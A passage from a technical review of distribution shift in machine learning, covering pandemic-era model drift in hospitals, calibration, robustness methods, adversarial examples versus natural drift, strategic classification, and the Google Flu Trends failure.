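The evidence for this is thin. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data, and the retrained neural network also did much worse than the old one on held-out cases from its own training period, almost all of which were from before the pandemic (an AUC of 0.877 instead of 0.942). The more likely cause is that the second round of tuning happened to produce a worse model. The retrained XGBoost also seems to have been tested on fewer patients. It caught 46% of the deaths, with a margin of error from 19% to 75%, which matches 6 of 13 deaths, but 61 patients died in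 those months. In the second wave, the two versions of XGBoost performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.942 and 0.944.

Roland, Böck and colleagues had better results with frequent retraining at a hospital in Linz, Austria (*Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, 2022). Every month from June to December 2020, they trained a new XGBoost model on past blood tests and compared its AUC on one month's data with its AUC in the following month. The two AUCs differed significantly only in December. Their models diagnosed COVID-19 itself, so unlike the Munich models they needed data from the pandemic. Andonov and colleagues' advice to run the old and new models side by side for a while suits both situations.

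### Ranking and calibration

Neither Munich study measured calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted 10% risk of death will die. The studies' main measures, AUC and AUPR, depend only on how a model ranks patients, so both would stay the same if the model halved every patient's predicted risk. A hospital that reserves intensive-care beds for patients above a certain risk needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

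AUC and calibration can change separately. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUC for all three conditions stayed stable through the pandemic, with no significant difference between years. At one hospital, however, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The share of patients there with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably happened because patient records became longer.

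These results do not contradict the decline in Munich. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues evaluated their predictions at the end of each hospital stay, when the record contained far more information than a surgeon has before an operation. They also averaged over whole years, which could hide two bad months in spring 2020. The researchers did not follow a version trained without partial records over the same years, so the stable AUCs do not show that training on partial records protected the models.

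*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* gives a smaller example from anaesthesia. The model still ranked 152 later patients well by risk (AUC 0.88), but its calibration slope was 0.58 instead of the ideal 1, which means that its high predictions were too high and its low ones too low. None of the inputs had changed significantly, so a drift alarm on the inputs would probably not have gone off.

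Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A hospital can keep the model and refit only the curve that converts its scores into probabilities, as Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest. This takes far fewer labels than retraining, but those labels have to come from the new period.

### Intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested methods designed for distribution shift. The study used records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, divided into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, develop sepsis within a week or need a ventilator within a day. The data end before the pandemic, so the study concerns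 ordinary drift in hospital care.

Performance fell most for sepsis prediction. On 2017–2019 records, a model trained on 2008–2010 records had an AUC 0.090 lower than a model trained on 2017–2019 records. The researchers then trained models on all records from 2008 to 2016, with ordinary training or one of five other methods: invariant risk minimisation, GroupDRO, CORAL, maximum mean discrepancy and domain adversarial learning. They also used the last three for domain adaptation, with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019.

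Some of these models did slightly better than ordinarily trained ones and others slightly worse, with differences in AUC from −0.003 to 0.050. Guo and colleagues consider these differences small, although 0.050 is about the largest gain from adding six more years of ordinary training data. Each training method has a setting that controls how strongly it influences training. Tuning usually selected a low value, which left the model close to an ordinary one, and higher values did not improve the results.

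Guo and colleagues expressed their sepsis results as numbers of patients. About 11 of every 100 people admitted to intensive care develop sepsis, and the model raises an alarm if the predicted risk is above 10%.

| Training data | Test period | Missed cases among 11 with sepsis | False alarms among 89 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
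| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with domain adversarial learning and 1,500 unlabelled newer records | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Drift led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Adding newer labelled data reduced missed cases from five to three, and adaptation then made almost no difference. The model trained on 2017–2019 data, in the last row, misses one more case than the two above it but raises fewer false alarms. With a fixed threshold, such differences can come from calibration as well as ranking, so the comparison needs care.

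Tests outside medicine had similar results. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reviews several benchmarks of robustness to shift. In Wild-Time, a collection of datasets that change over time, none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training. In TableShift, robustness methods slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data, but all of them lost accuracy on the familiar data.

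### Models pretrained on simulated drift

Helli and colleagues tried a different approach, in which a model learns from millions of artificial examples how data drift. They started from TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole table of labelled records as its input and predicts the missing labels in new rows, without being refitted to each table. Their version works as follows:

1. A program generates an artificial dataset from a random causal model, in which each variable depends on a few others plus noise. Some variables become the inputs and one becomes the label.
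2. A second random model changes the strength of some of these links over time, so the data drift.
3. The network sees the earlier records with their labels and learns to predict the labels of later ones.
4. After about 30 million such datasets, the developers fix the network. A user then gives it a real table with dates, and it predicts the labels for later dates in seconds.

The researchers tested it on eight artificial datasets and ten real ones. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities. The best competitor may differ between columns.

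| Results on later periods | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, best competitor | 0.749 | 66.5% | 0.164 |
| Artificial data, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 75.4% | 0.126 |
| Real data, best competitor | 0.820 | 71.2% | 0.083 |
| Real data, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.822 | 73.6% | 0.062 |

The new model's gain over the standard TabPFN was large on artificial data. In one artificial dataset, clusters of points move steadily across a chart, and the model has to use four known periods to predict their paths through three unknown ones. It had been trained on millions of problems of this general kind. On real data, the gain in AUC was well within the margin of error, while accuracy and calibration improved more clearly. The new model ranked cases about as well as the standard version, but its predictions about the future were less overconfident, which is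 still useful to a hospital that acts on predicted risks. It did slightly worse than the standard version on records from the training period, and it can handle only small datasets.

Cai and Ye's method is meant for inputs whose meaning changes gradually. A salary that counted as high in 2010 may be average in 2025, so a fixed cut-off for "high income" goes out of date. Their model adjusts each input x according to the date t:

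adjusted x = γ(t) × g(x, λ(t)) + β(t)

Here γ changes the scale, β moves all values up or down, and g is a curve that corrects for skewed data, with its shape set by λ. The model learns how γ, β and λ depend on the date.

They tested the adjustment on the eight industrial datasets in *TabReD*, split by date. Adding it to TabM, an ensemble of neural networks, improved results on seven of the eight, though one gain was negligible. TabM's average rank among all the methods tested improved from 7.25 to 3.50, ahead of the best tree-based model, CatBoost, at 4.38. The adjusted TabM beat CatBoost on five datasets, tied on one and lost on two. The improvements were small. On restaurant cooking times, for example, TabM's error fell by less than 1%.

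Both methods use the date to extend a trend. They can help with inflation or a slow change in the mix of patients if the change has begun in the training data and continues in the same direction. For such a model, the date in April 2020 would have indicated only that a month had passed since March. Madaan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they extended trends in a model's parameters.

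Newer pretrained models for tables show no special weakness or strength on data split by date. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets, some of them split by date. The pretrained models competed well with tuned conventional ones on tables of up to 100,000 rows but fell behind on larger ones. They also seemed to do worse on date-based splits, but most of those datasets were large, and the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for size. The study compares models with each other, so it does not show how much performance each one lost over time. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures performance loss directly, but for shifts between groups and places. Every pretrained model did worse on the shifted data, although the average loss in AUC was only about 0.012 for those pretrained on artificial data alone.

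Developers are now simulating more kinds of failure. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a pretraining scheme that simulates hidden common causes, shifted inputs, and columns that predict the label well in the training rows but are useless or misleading in the test rows. The order numbers in SAP's sales records may have been a real example of such a column. A model pretrained this way could learn to rely less on inputs that predict the label suspiciously well, but only for the kinds of failure its developers thought to simulate.

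Pretraining on large amounts of real data is another option. Holzinger and Colletti, whose yearbook and text experiments covered several decades, also tested large pretrained networks, which they kept fixed while training only a small final layer on the dated records. These models declined more slowly than models trained from scratch but were less accurate to begin with. The better choice depends on how long the model will be in use, since the pretrained model may take years to overtake the other. In medicine, *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites later work by Guo and colleagues in which models pretrained on patient records withstood change over time better than conventional ones.

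## Image classifiers: how drift differs from adversarial inputs

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect image classifiers from attackers, not from drift. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photo with changes too slight for anyone to notice. A large comparison of image classifiers in 2020 showed that defenses against such attacks gave little or no protection against natural differences between photos.

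### A change chosen to maximise the error

Suppose a classifier with parameters θ receives an image x whose right label is y. An attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attack as the choice of δ that makes the loss L as high as possible:

maximise over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y)

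S usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount ε. These changes are too small to alter what the picture shows, so the label y stays the same. The leaderboard described in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ranks models at an ε of 4/255, where 255 is the full range from black to white.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such small changes can be enough. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and a positive score means, say, "cat". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε lowers the score most by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights, each by ε. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

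Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A photo of a cat scores 3, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 95%. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. The new score is −2, and the probability of a cat is 12%.

If each pixel had instead gone up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05. The attacker changes each pixel by the same amount but moves the score 100 times as far by choosing the direction of each change.

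Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, although people could still read the digits.

An attacker targeting a neural network calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, because the networks in its tests were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The 10,000-pixel example, which is exact for a linear classifier, is therefore only a rough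 guide to a deep network.

### Adversarial training

The matching defence trains the model on the attacker's best moves:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

At each training step, the program searches for the change to each image, within a set S of allowed changes, that most increases the model's loss. It then adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which S limits how much each image can change. If the loss is low for the worst change in S, it is low for every change in S, but it may still be high for changes outside S.

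In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on adversarially altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of similar size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, because random noise rarely changes an image in the direction that causes errors. Under stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues' best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photos.

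Attackers can also study a defence for weak points. In *Deep Learning*, a talk on robustness, Carlini describes tests of 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. Attacks adapted to each defence reduced the accuracy of all 13 to roughly zero.

### What separates drift from an attack

| | Adversarial input | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone who wants the model to err | A change in the world, such as a lockdown |
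| Seeks the model's errors | Yes | No |
| What it alters | Single inputs | The whole population of cases |
| Right answer | Stays the same | Can change |
| Limit on its size | Set in advance, for example 4/255 per pixel | Usually unknown |
| Responds to defences | Yes | No |

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Under concept drift, the right answer can change even when the input stays the same, as it did for toilet paper at Instacart. Making the model less sensitive to small input changes could not have corrected those predictions.

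Drift is easier to deal with than adversarial inputs in two respects. Adversarial inputs are chosen to exploit a model's weak points, whereas drift may miss them, as it apparently did in the Canadian study of chest X-rays. Drift also does not change in response to repairs. When EDF's researchers adapted their forecasts to the lockdown, French households did not change their electricity use in response to the new model.

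### 204 models in 213 test conditions

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. The study tested 204 models that classify photos into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection whose main training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They included 78 ordinary models, 86 that used some method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data.

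The 213 test conditions included synthetic and natural shifts. Synthetic shifts are computer-made changes to existing photos, such as noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Natural shifts use unaltered photos from another source. ImageNetV2 contains new photos gathered by repeating the original collection process, and ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles. Other tests use neighbouring frames of a video.

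A model that is more accurate on ordinary photos usually does better on shifted ones too. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted photos from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted photos − β(accuracy on standard photos)

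A second measure, relative robustness or τ, is the change in accuracy on shifted photos when developers add a robustness method to a model. A method can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on the standard test get 64% on shifted photos, and those with 60% get 47%. A robustness method turns a 76% model into one that gets 60% on standard photos and 50% on shifted ones. Its effective robustness is 50 − 47 = 3 points, but its relative robustness is 50 − 64 = −14 points, so a user would be better off with the original model.

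On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly for ordinary models. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts) had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to attacks would therefore have given a developer almost no information about how it would handle new photos.

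More training data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small and uneven. In the best result on ImageNetV2, a model lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another model, trained on 300 times as much data as the ordinary ones, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of its size, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

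There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an image before and after an attack. But these models were less accurate to begin with, and their relative robustness on the first set averaged −8.5 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

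None of these tests measured drift over time. Reviewers had also checked that the labels on the natural photos were correct, so the right answer for a picture of a dog was still "dog". Concept drift was part of the problem in several of the pandemic cases, but here the models' robustness did not carry over even without it.

### What larger and more varied data changed

Results on natural shifts improved soon after the study. CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

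To find the cause, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photos and trained one model on the photos with captions and another on the same photos with class labels. The captions made no real difference to effective robustness. Further experiments suggested that the main cause was the variety of CLIP's training images, rather than their number, the captions or the training objective.

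By 2025, the best models had improved further. In the table, "names only" means the model received the names of the classes and chose the one that best matched each photo, without further training on ImageNet. "Fitted layer" means researchers kept the model fixed and trained a final layer on ImageNet. The "names only" results come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and the "fitted layer" results come from *DINOv3* (2025). ImageNet-A consists of photos that an older model, ResNet-50, got wrong.

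| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, names only | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
| Perception Encoder, fitted layer | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, names only | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP 2, fitted layer | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3, fitted layer | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 86.9% |

Given only the class names, Perception Encoder scored 5.2 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Fitting a layer to ImageNet raised its ImageNet score by 3.9 points, but the gap between the two datasets grew to 7.7 points and accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 8 points. SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern. The two studies may have set up ObjectNet differently, but the results agree with earlier work, cited by Fang and colleagues, in which effective robustness declined as developers fine-tuned a model. Specialising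 in one source of data can reduce accuracy on others, even when the model has already been trained on billions of images.

The high scores on ImageNet-A are less impressive than they look, because the dataset consists of photos that one model, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues had already noticed that accuracy on these photos rises sharply for models only slightly better than ResNet-50.

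It is also unclear how many of these tests still contain anything new to the models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 7.9% of about 200 million web images were renditions such as drawings and paintings, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A CLIP model trained only on 57 million natural photos did much worse on renditions, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to paintings had come from seeing paintings in training.

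*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photo from tiles of other pictures. The researchers compared 58 models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, so at least some of the progress extends to unfamiliar images. Knowing the shift in advance was still a large advantage. Training one model on the distortions raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on photos covered with stickers, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled photos.

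*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. More data improved robustness, but data quality, model design and the training objective mattered more. The paper's "attacks" include random noise, masks and changes of style, so its results mostly measure robustness to shifts and give little evidence about robustness to changes optimised against a particular model.

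Training on web images has not removed the vulnerability to such changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports attacks on two models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA's accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points as the attacks were allowed to alter the pictures more, and Llama 3.2 Vision's fell by about 10.

Newer models handle natural shifts much better than those of 2020, but adversarial training still does not appear to be the reason. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP models with adversarially fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions scored 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on photos of objects with misleading words attached, both lower than the ordinary models. SigLIP 2 did best overall.

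### The case for treating them as one problem

Some researchers regard adversarial inputs as the worst case of distribution shift. In *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer calls an adversarial example "the nearest error". If a model makes any errors, one of them must be closest to a given image, and an attacker only has to find it.

Gilmer illustrates this with random noise, measuring the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If noise of size 79 causes errors 1% of the time, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, an attacker needs a change of only about 0.5 to cause an error.

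These figures fit a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values). Noise of size 79 moves such an image by about 79/√150,528, or 0.2, in any one direction. A normally distributed amount exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary is about 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.47 away. To double this distance, developers would have to cut the error rate under noise from 1% to about two in a million. On this view, it makes more sense to reduce errors under many kinds of shift than to defend against the nearest error.

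The formula for adversarial training partly supports treating drift and adversarial inputs together. If a natural shift moves every input by less than ε and leaves the labels unchanged, the model's average loss cannot exceed its average loss under attack. The results on video frames are consistent with this. But the limit holds only for changes in S, the set allowed to the attacker, and a new camera angle changes pixel values by far more than 4/255 of their range. A lockdown can also change the labels. Adversarial inputs are one kind of distribution shift, and a defence against them protects against only a small part of the others.

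The two sides disagree less about what to do. Gilmer, like Taori and colleagues, warns that tests on data from the training distribution overstate how well models work in use, and wants tests on a wider range of shifts. Neither side regards resistance to tiny pixel changes as a sufficient measure of robustness. Gilmer adds that adversarial training improves resistance to some corruptions and worsens it for others, because it makes models rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns. Taori and colleagues still consider adversarial inputs a security problem, whether or not research on them helps with natural shifts.

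Carlini, who worked on the 2020 study, describes attacks and natural shifts as two kinds of distribution shift. The talk's advice for both is to train on more data and on "the distribution shift you care about". Carlini considers both hard to solve because a developer has to know which shift that will be.

### People who adapt to a model

Spam, fraud and applications for loans or jobs fall between drift and attack. Individuals change their behaviour to get a better result from the model, and when enough of them do, the population changes. The model itself causes this kind of drift, unlike the drift caused by a lockdown.

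People who try to fool classifiers rarely limit themselves to changes that nobody can see. Gilmer mentions pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright filter, and Tumblr users who fooled that site's filter with pictures of owls.

Suppose a bank's model blocks many fraudulent transfers of $900, so the fraudsters switch to $400. Of 10,000 transfers of about $400, 10 used to be fraudulent, or 0.1%. Adding 100 fraudulent transfers raises the share to 1.1%. An honest customer's $400 transfer now looks more suspicious, although the customer has done nothing differently. The fraudsters' attempt to evade the model has caused concept drift.

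Research on strategic classification describes such behaviour as a trade-off. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and does so if a favourable decision is worth more than the cost. The cost limits the change, as ε does for an attacker, but it differs between people and the model's owner may not know it.

For example, a lender approves applicants who have at least $5,000 in the bank. Approval is worth $300 to each applicant, and borrowing money from a friend for the day costs $100 per $1,000. Anyone with at least $2,000 but less than $5,000 will borrow the difference. The lender sees many more balances of exactly $5,000, and more of the applicants with that balance default than before.

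If the lender knows the costs, it can raise the limit to $8,000. Only people with at least $5,000 of their own will find it worthwhile to reach the new limit, so the lender approves the same people it originally intended to. But applicants with between $5,000 and $8,000 now have to pay for an approval they used to get for free.

A lender can also choose inputs that are worth improving. Applicants who pay off other debts may become more likely to repay the loan, whereas borrowing money to raise their bank balance does not help them repay. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that models based on causes of the outcome can stay accurate after people adapt, while other inputs lose their connection to the outcome. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) draws the same distinction in a study of people who ask a language model how to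 respond to a published rule. The language model's advice could make both honest improvement and gaming easier.

Keeping the rule secret is not always better. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work on the "price of opacity" when people have to work out a hidden rule. It also cites a result that releasing some information can improve accuracy.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it will later receive. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) includes cases where using the model changes P(y|x) as well as the inputs. Repeated retraining can sometimes catch up with these changes. Suppose the lender raises its limit by $1,000, applicants respond by showing $500 more, and the lender raises the limit again by that $500. If applicants always match half of each increase, the next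 increases are $250, $125 and so on, and the limit settles $2,000 above where it started, but it never settles if they match every increase in full.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a related result for conformal prediction sets. It uses a number, L, to measure how strongly people respond to the model. L is low when people's features are hard to change. If L is below 1, useful sets with the promised coverage are possible, though they may have to be larger. If L is 1 or more, people can change their features at least as fast as the model changes, and only trivial sets have the promised coverage. A lender in that position would do better to look for inputs that are harder to fake.

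## Why sampling past data more carefully would not have covered the pandemic

In the surgical and intensive-care studies, no training method clearly beat ordinary training, so the remaining option for prevention is better training data. Better data fixes some faults, but nobody in 2019 could have collected records of how people shop, travel or use hospitals during a COVID-19 lockdown.

### Faults that better sampling cures

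*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines selection bias as a fault in how developers select training data that makes the data misrepresent the population the model will serve. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients come from rural clinics that are missing from the training data, and the model is wrong on 25% of them and 10% of other patients, for an overall error rate of 13%. If adding rural records cuts the rural error rate to 12%, the overall rate falls to 10.4%.

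The checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends more inclusive datasets when groups of patients are missing from the data. It recommends retraining or using separate models at different times of year to handle seasonal illness. All its remedies for new diseases and other "black swan" events come after they occur.

More careful sampling can fill a gap in the data only if the events missing from it have already started happening. Rural clinics were treating patients in 2019, so someone only had to collect their records. No American supermarket was yet serving customers under a stay-at-home order, so there were no records of how people shopped under one.

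### Millions of rows from one regime

A grocery app with three million orders from 2017 to 2019 has a large sample of ordinary shopping, but it covers only three years. If each year independently has a chance p of a shock, the chance of three years without one is (1 − p)³, which is 5% when p is 63%. At 95% confidence, three years without a shock therefore rule out only yearly chances above 63%.

If ten years of data contain no pandemic, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly probability of one is 26%. The limit falls to 9.5% with thirty years and 3% with a hundred. These figures assume that the years are independent, which may not be true, and even a hundred-year record would contain little information about how a pandemic affects grocery apps.

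A standard formula from survey statistics shows why more orders from the same years do not help. If N records come from equally large groups of m, and a share ρ of the variation is between groups, the records carry as much information about the long-run average as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a million orders a year and only 1% of the variation between years, three million orders are worth about 300. Thirty million orders from the same three years are still worth about 300. Even this is optimistic, because the developer has to estimate ρ from three quiet years, which makes it look smaller than it is.

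### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose two worlds have identical records up to today, but next month shoppers find a certain item 95% of the time in the normal world and 50% of the time in the shock world. A developer who has only these records must make the same forecast for both. The two errors add up to at least 45 percentage points, so the forecast is off by at least 22.5 points in at least one world.

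Suppose the developer somehow knows that the shock has a 1% chance of occurring, but none of the model's inputs help predict when. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average, 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.55%.

| Forecast | Error in a normal month | Error in the shock | Expected squared error (points²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 points | 45 points | 20.3 |
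| 94.55% | 0.45 points | 44.55 points | 20.0 |
| 72.5% | 22.5 points | 22.5 points | 506 |
| 50% | 45 points | 0 points | 2,005 |

Knowing the exact chance of a shock lowers the expected squared error by only 1%, and the best forecast is almost as wrong as the naive one during the shock. A forecast of 72.5% would be best only if the developer counted errors in the shock 99 times as heavily as errors in normal months. With that forecast, an app that lists only items with at least an 80% chance of being found would hide the item in every normal month.

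### What the adaptation bound leaves unknown

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general limit on how much worse a yes-or-no classifier can do on new data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound for a model h from a set of candidate models H is

new error of h ≤ old error of h + d/2 + λ

The distance d compares how often models disagree in the two periods. Each pair of models in H disagrees on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair. The best joint error λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in H can achieve.

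The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the share of new cases on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most their disagreement on old cases plus d/2.
3. Their disagreement on old cases is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

Before deployment, a developer can estimate only the old error. Estimating the distance d requires inputs from the new period, and estimating λ requires labels from that period too. In the two-worlds example, suppose the inputs stay the same and the model always predicts "found". Its old error is 5%, d is 0, and in the shock world λ is 5% + 50% = 55%. The bound is therefore 5% + 0 + 55% = 60%, and the actual new error is 50%. The whole increase comes through λ, which a developer cannot estimate from old data, however much they collect.

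This is only an upper limit, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, no method can guarantee low error when only d or only λ is small. However many labelled old cases and unlabelled new inputs a method has, some possible relation between inputs and outcomes gives it at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the new cases. Assuming pure covariate shift does not help, because the new inputs may never exactly match the old ones, so the old cases need not determine the new outcomes.

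Importance weighting can also backfire, as a grocery version of one of their examples shows. Each item has a popularity between 0 and 1, and in the old records shoppers found all items except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The model can use only one cut-off, predicting "found" below it and "not found" above it. The best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, which is wrong for items above 0.9. Customers then start ordering only items above 0.9, so weighting moves the cut-off to 1. If shoppers still find these items, weighting cuts the error from 100% to 0%. If the items have sold out, it raises the error from 0% to 100%. The old records and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them whether weighting will help.

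These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. But the theorems rule out a guarantee that it will work without labels from the new period or a justified assumption about those labels.

### Google Flu Trends in 2009

Google had run into the same problem a decade earlier. In November 2008 it launched Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its developers started with 50 million common search queries and kept the 40 or so that best matched official figures (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). They held out one flu season as a test, and the model did about as well on it as on the seasons used for fitting.

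All five years of data contained only seasonal flu. Before swine flu emerged in spring 2009, commentators had warned that people might search differently in a pandemic, but Cook and colleagues write that there was no way to test this without one.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends estimates with official figures. In the table, excess illness is the sum of the weekly percentage points by which flu-like visits exceeded their normal baseline.

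| Excess illness, United States | Official figures | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Autumn 2009 | 59.2 | – | 43.8 |
| 2012–13 season | 27.3 | – | 73.2 |

The original model missed almost the whole first wave. The retrained model did well for spring 2009, and Cook and colleagues report that its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with official figures for the wave, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had fitted the retrained model to data from that wave, so its results are not forecasts. Olson and colleagues found a much higher correlation for the original model, probably because they included two weeks of intense news coverage that Cook and colleagues left out. But a high correlation does not mean that the estimates were at the right level, and the original model's estimates stayed near the usual summer level.

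The model failed partly because people searched less for complications of flu, and such searches made up 42% of the original model's search volume. Before 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had all followed the official figures closely. During the pandemic, only "symptoms of flu" still did. Sampling more queries or states from the same five years would not have shown which of the three to trust.

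Even with the pandemic in its training data, the model overestimated the 2012–13 season by a factor of 2.7. Olson and colleagues think searches prompted by news coverage may have caused the error. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance.

### Predictions, stress tests and better inputs

Epidemiologists had long predicted another pandemic, but developers could not have worked out from that prediction when it would start or how it would change demand for toilet paper. A company can still use such a warning to prepare its staff and systems, even if its forecasts hardly change.

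In *This is not a drill* (Kahn, March 2020), Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, suggested that data scientists and business experts simulate a crisis together. For example, they could ask what a supply system would do if thousands of people ordered six months' worth of toilet paper in a week. They could also look for similar events in their records, such as Hurricane Sandy or the 1973 oil crisis.

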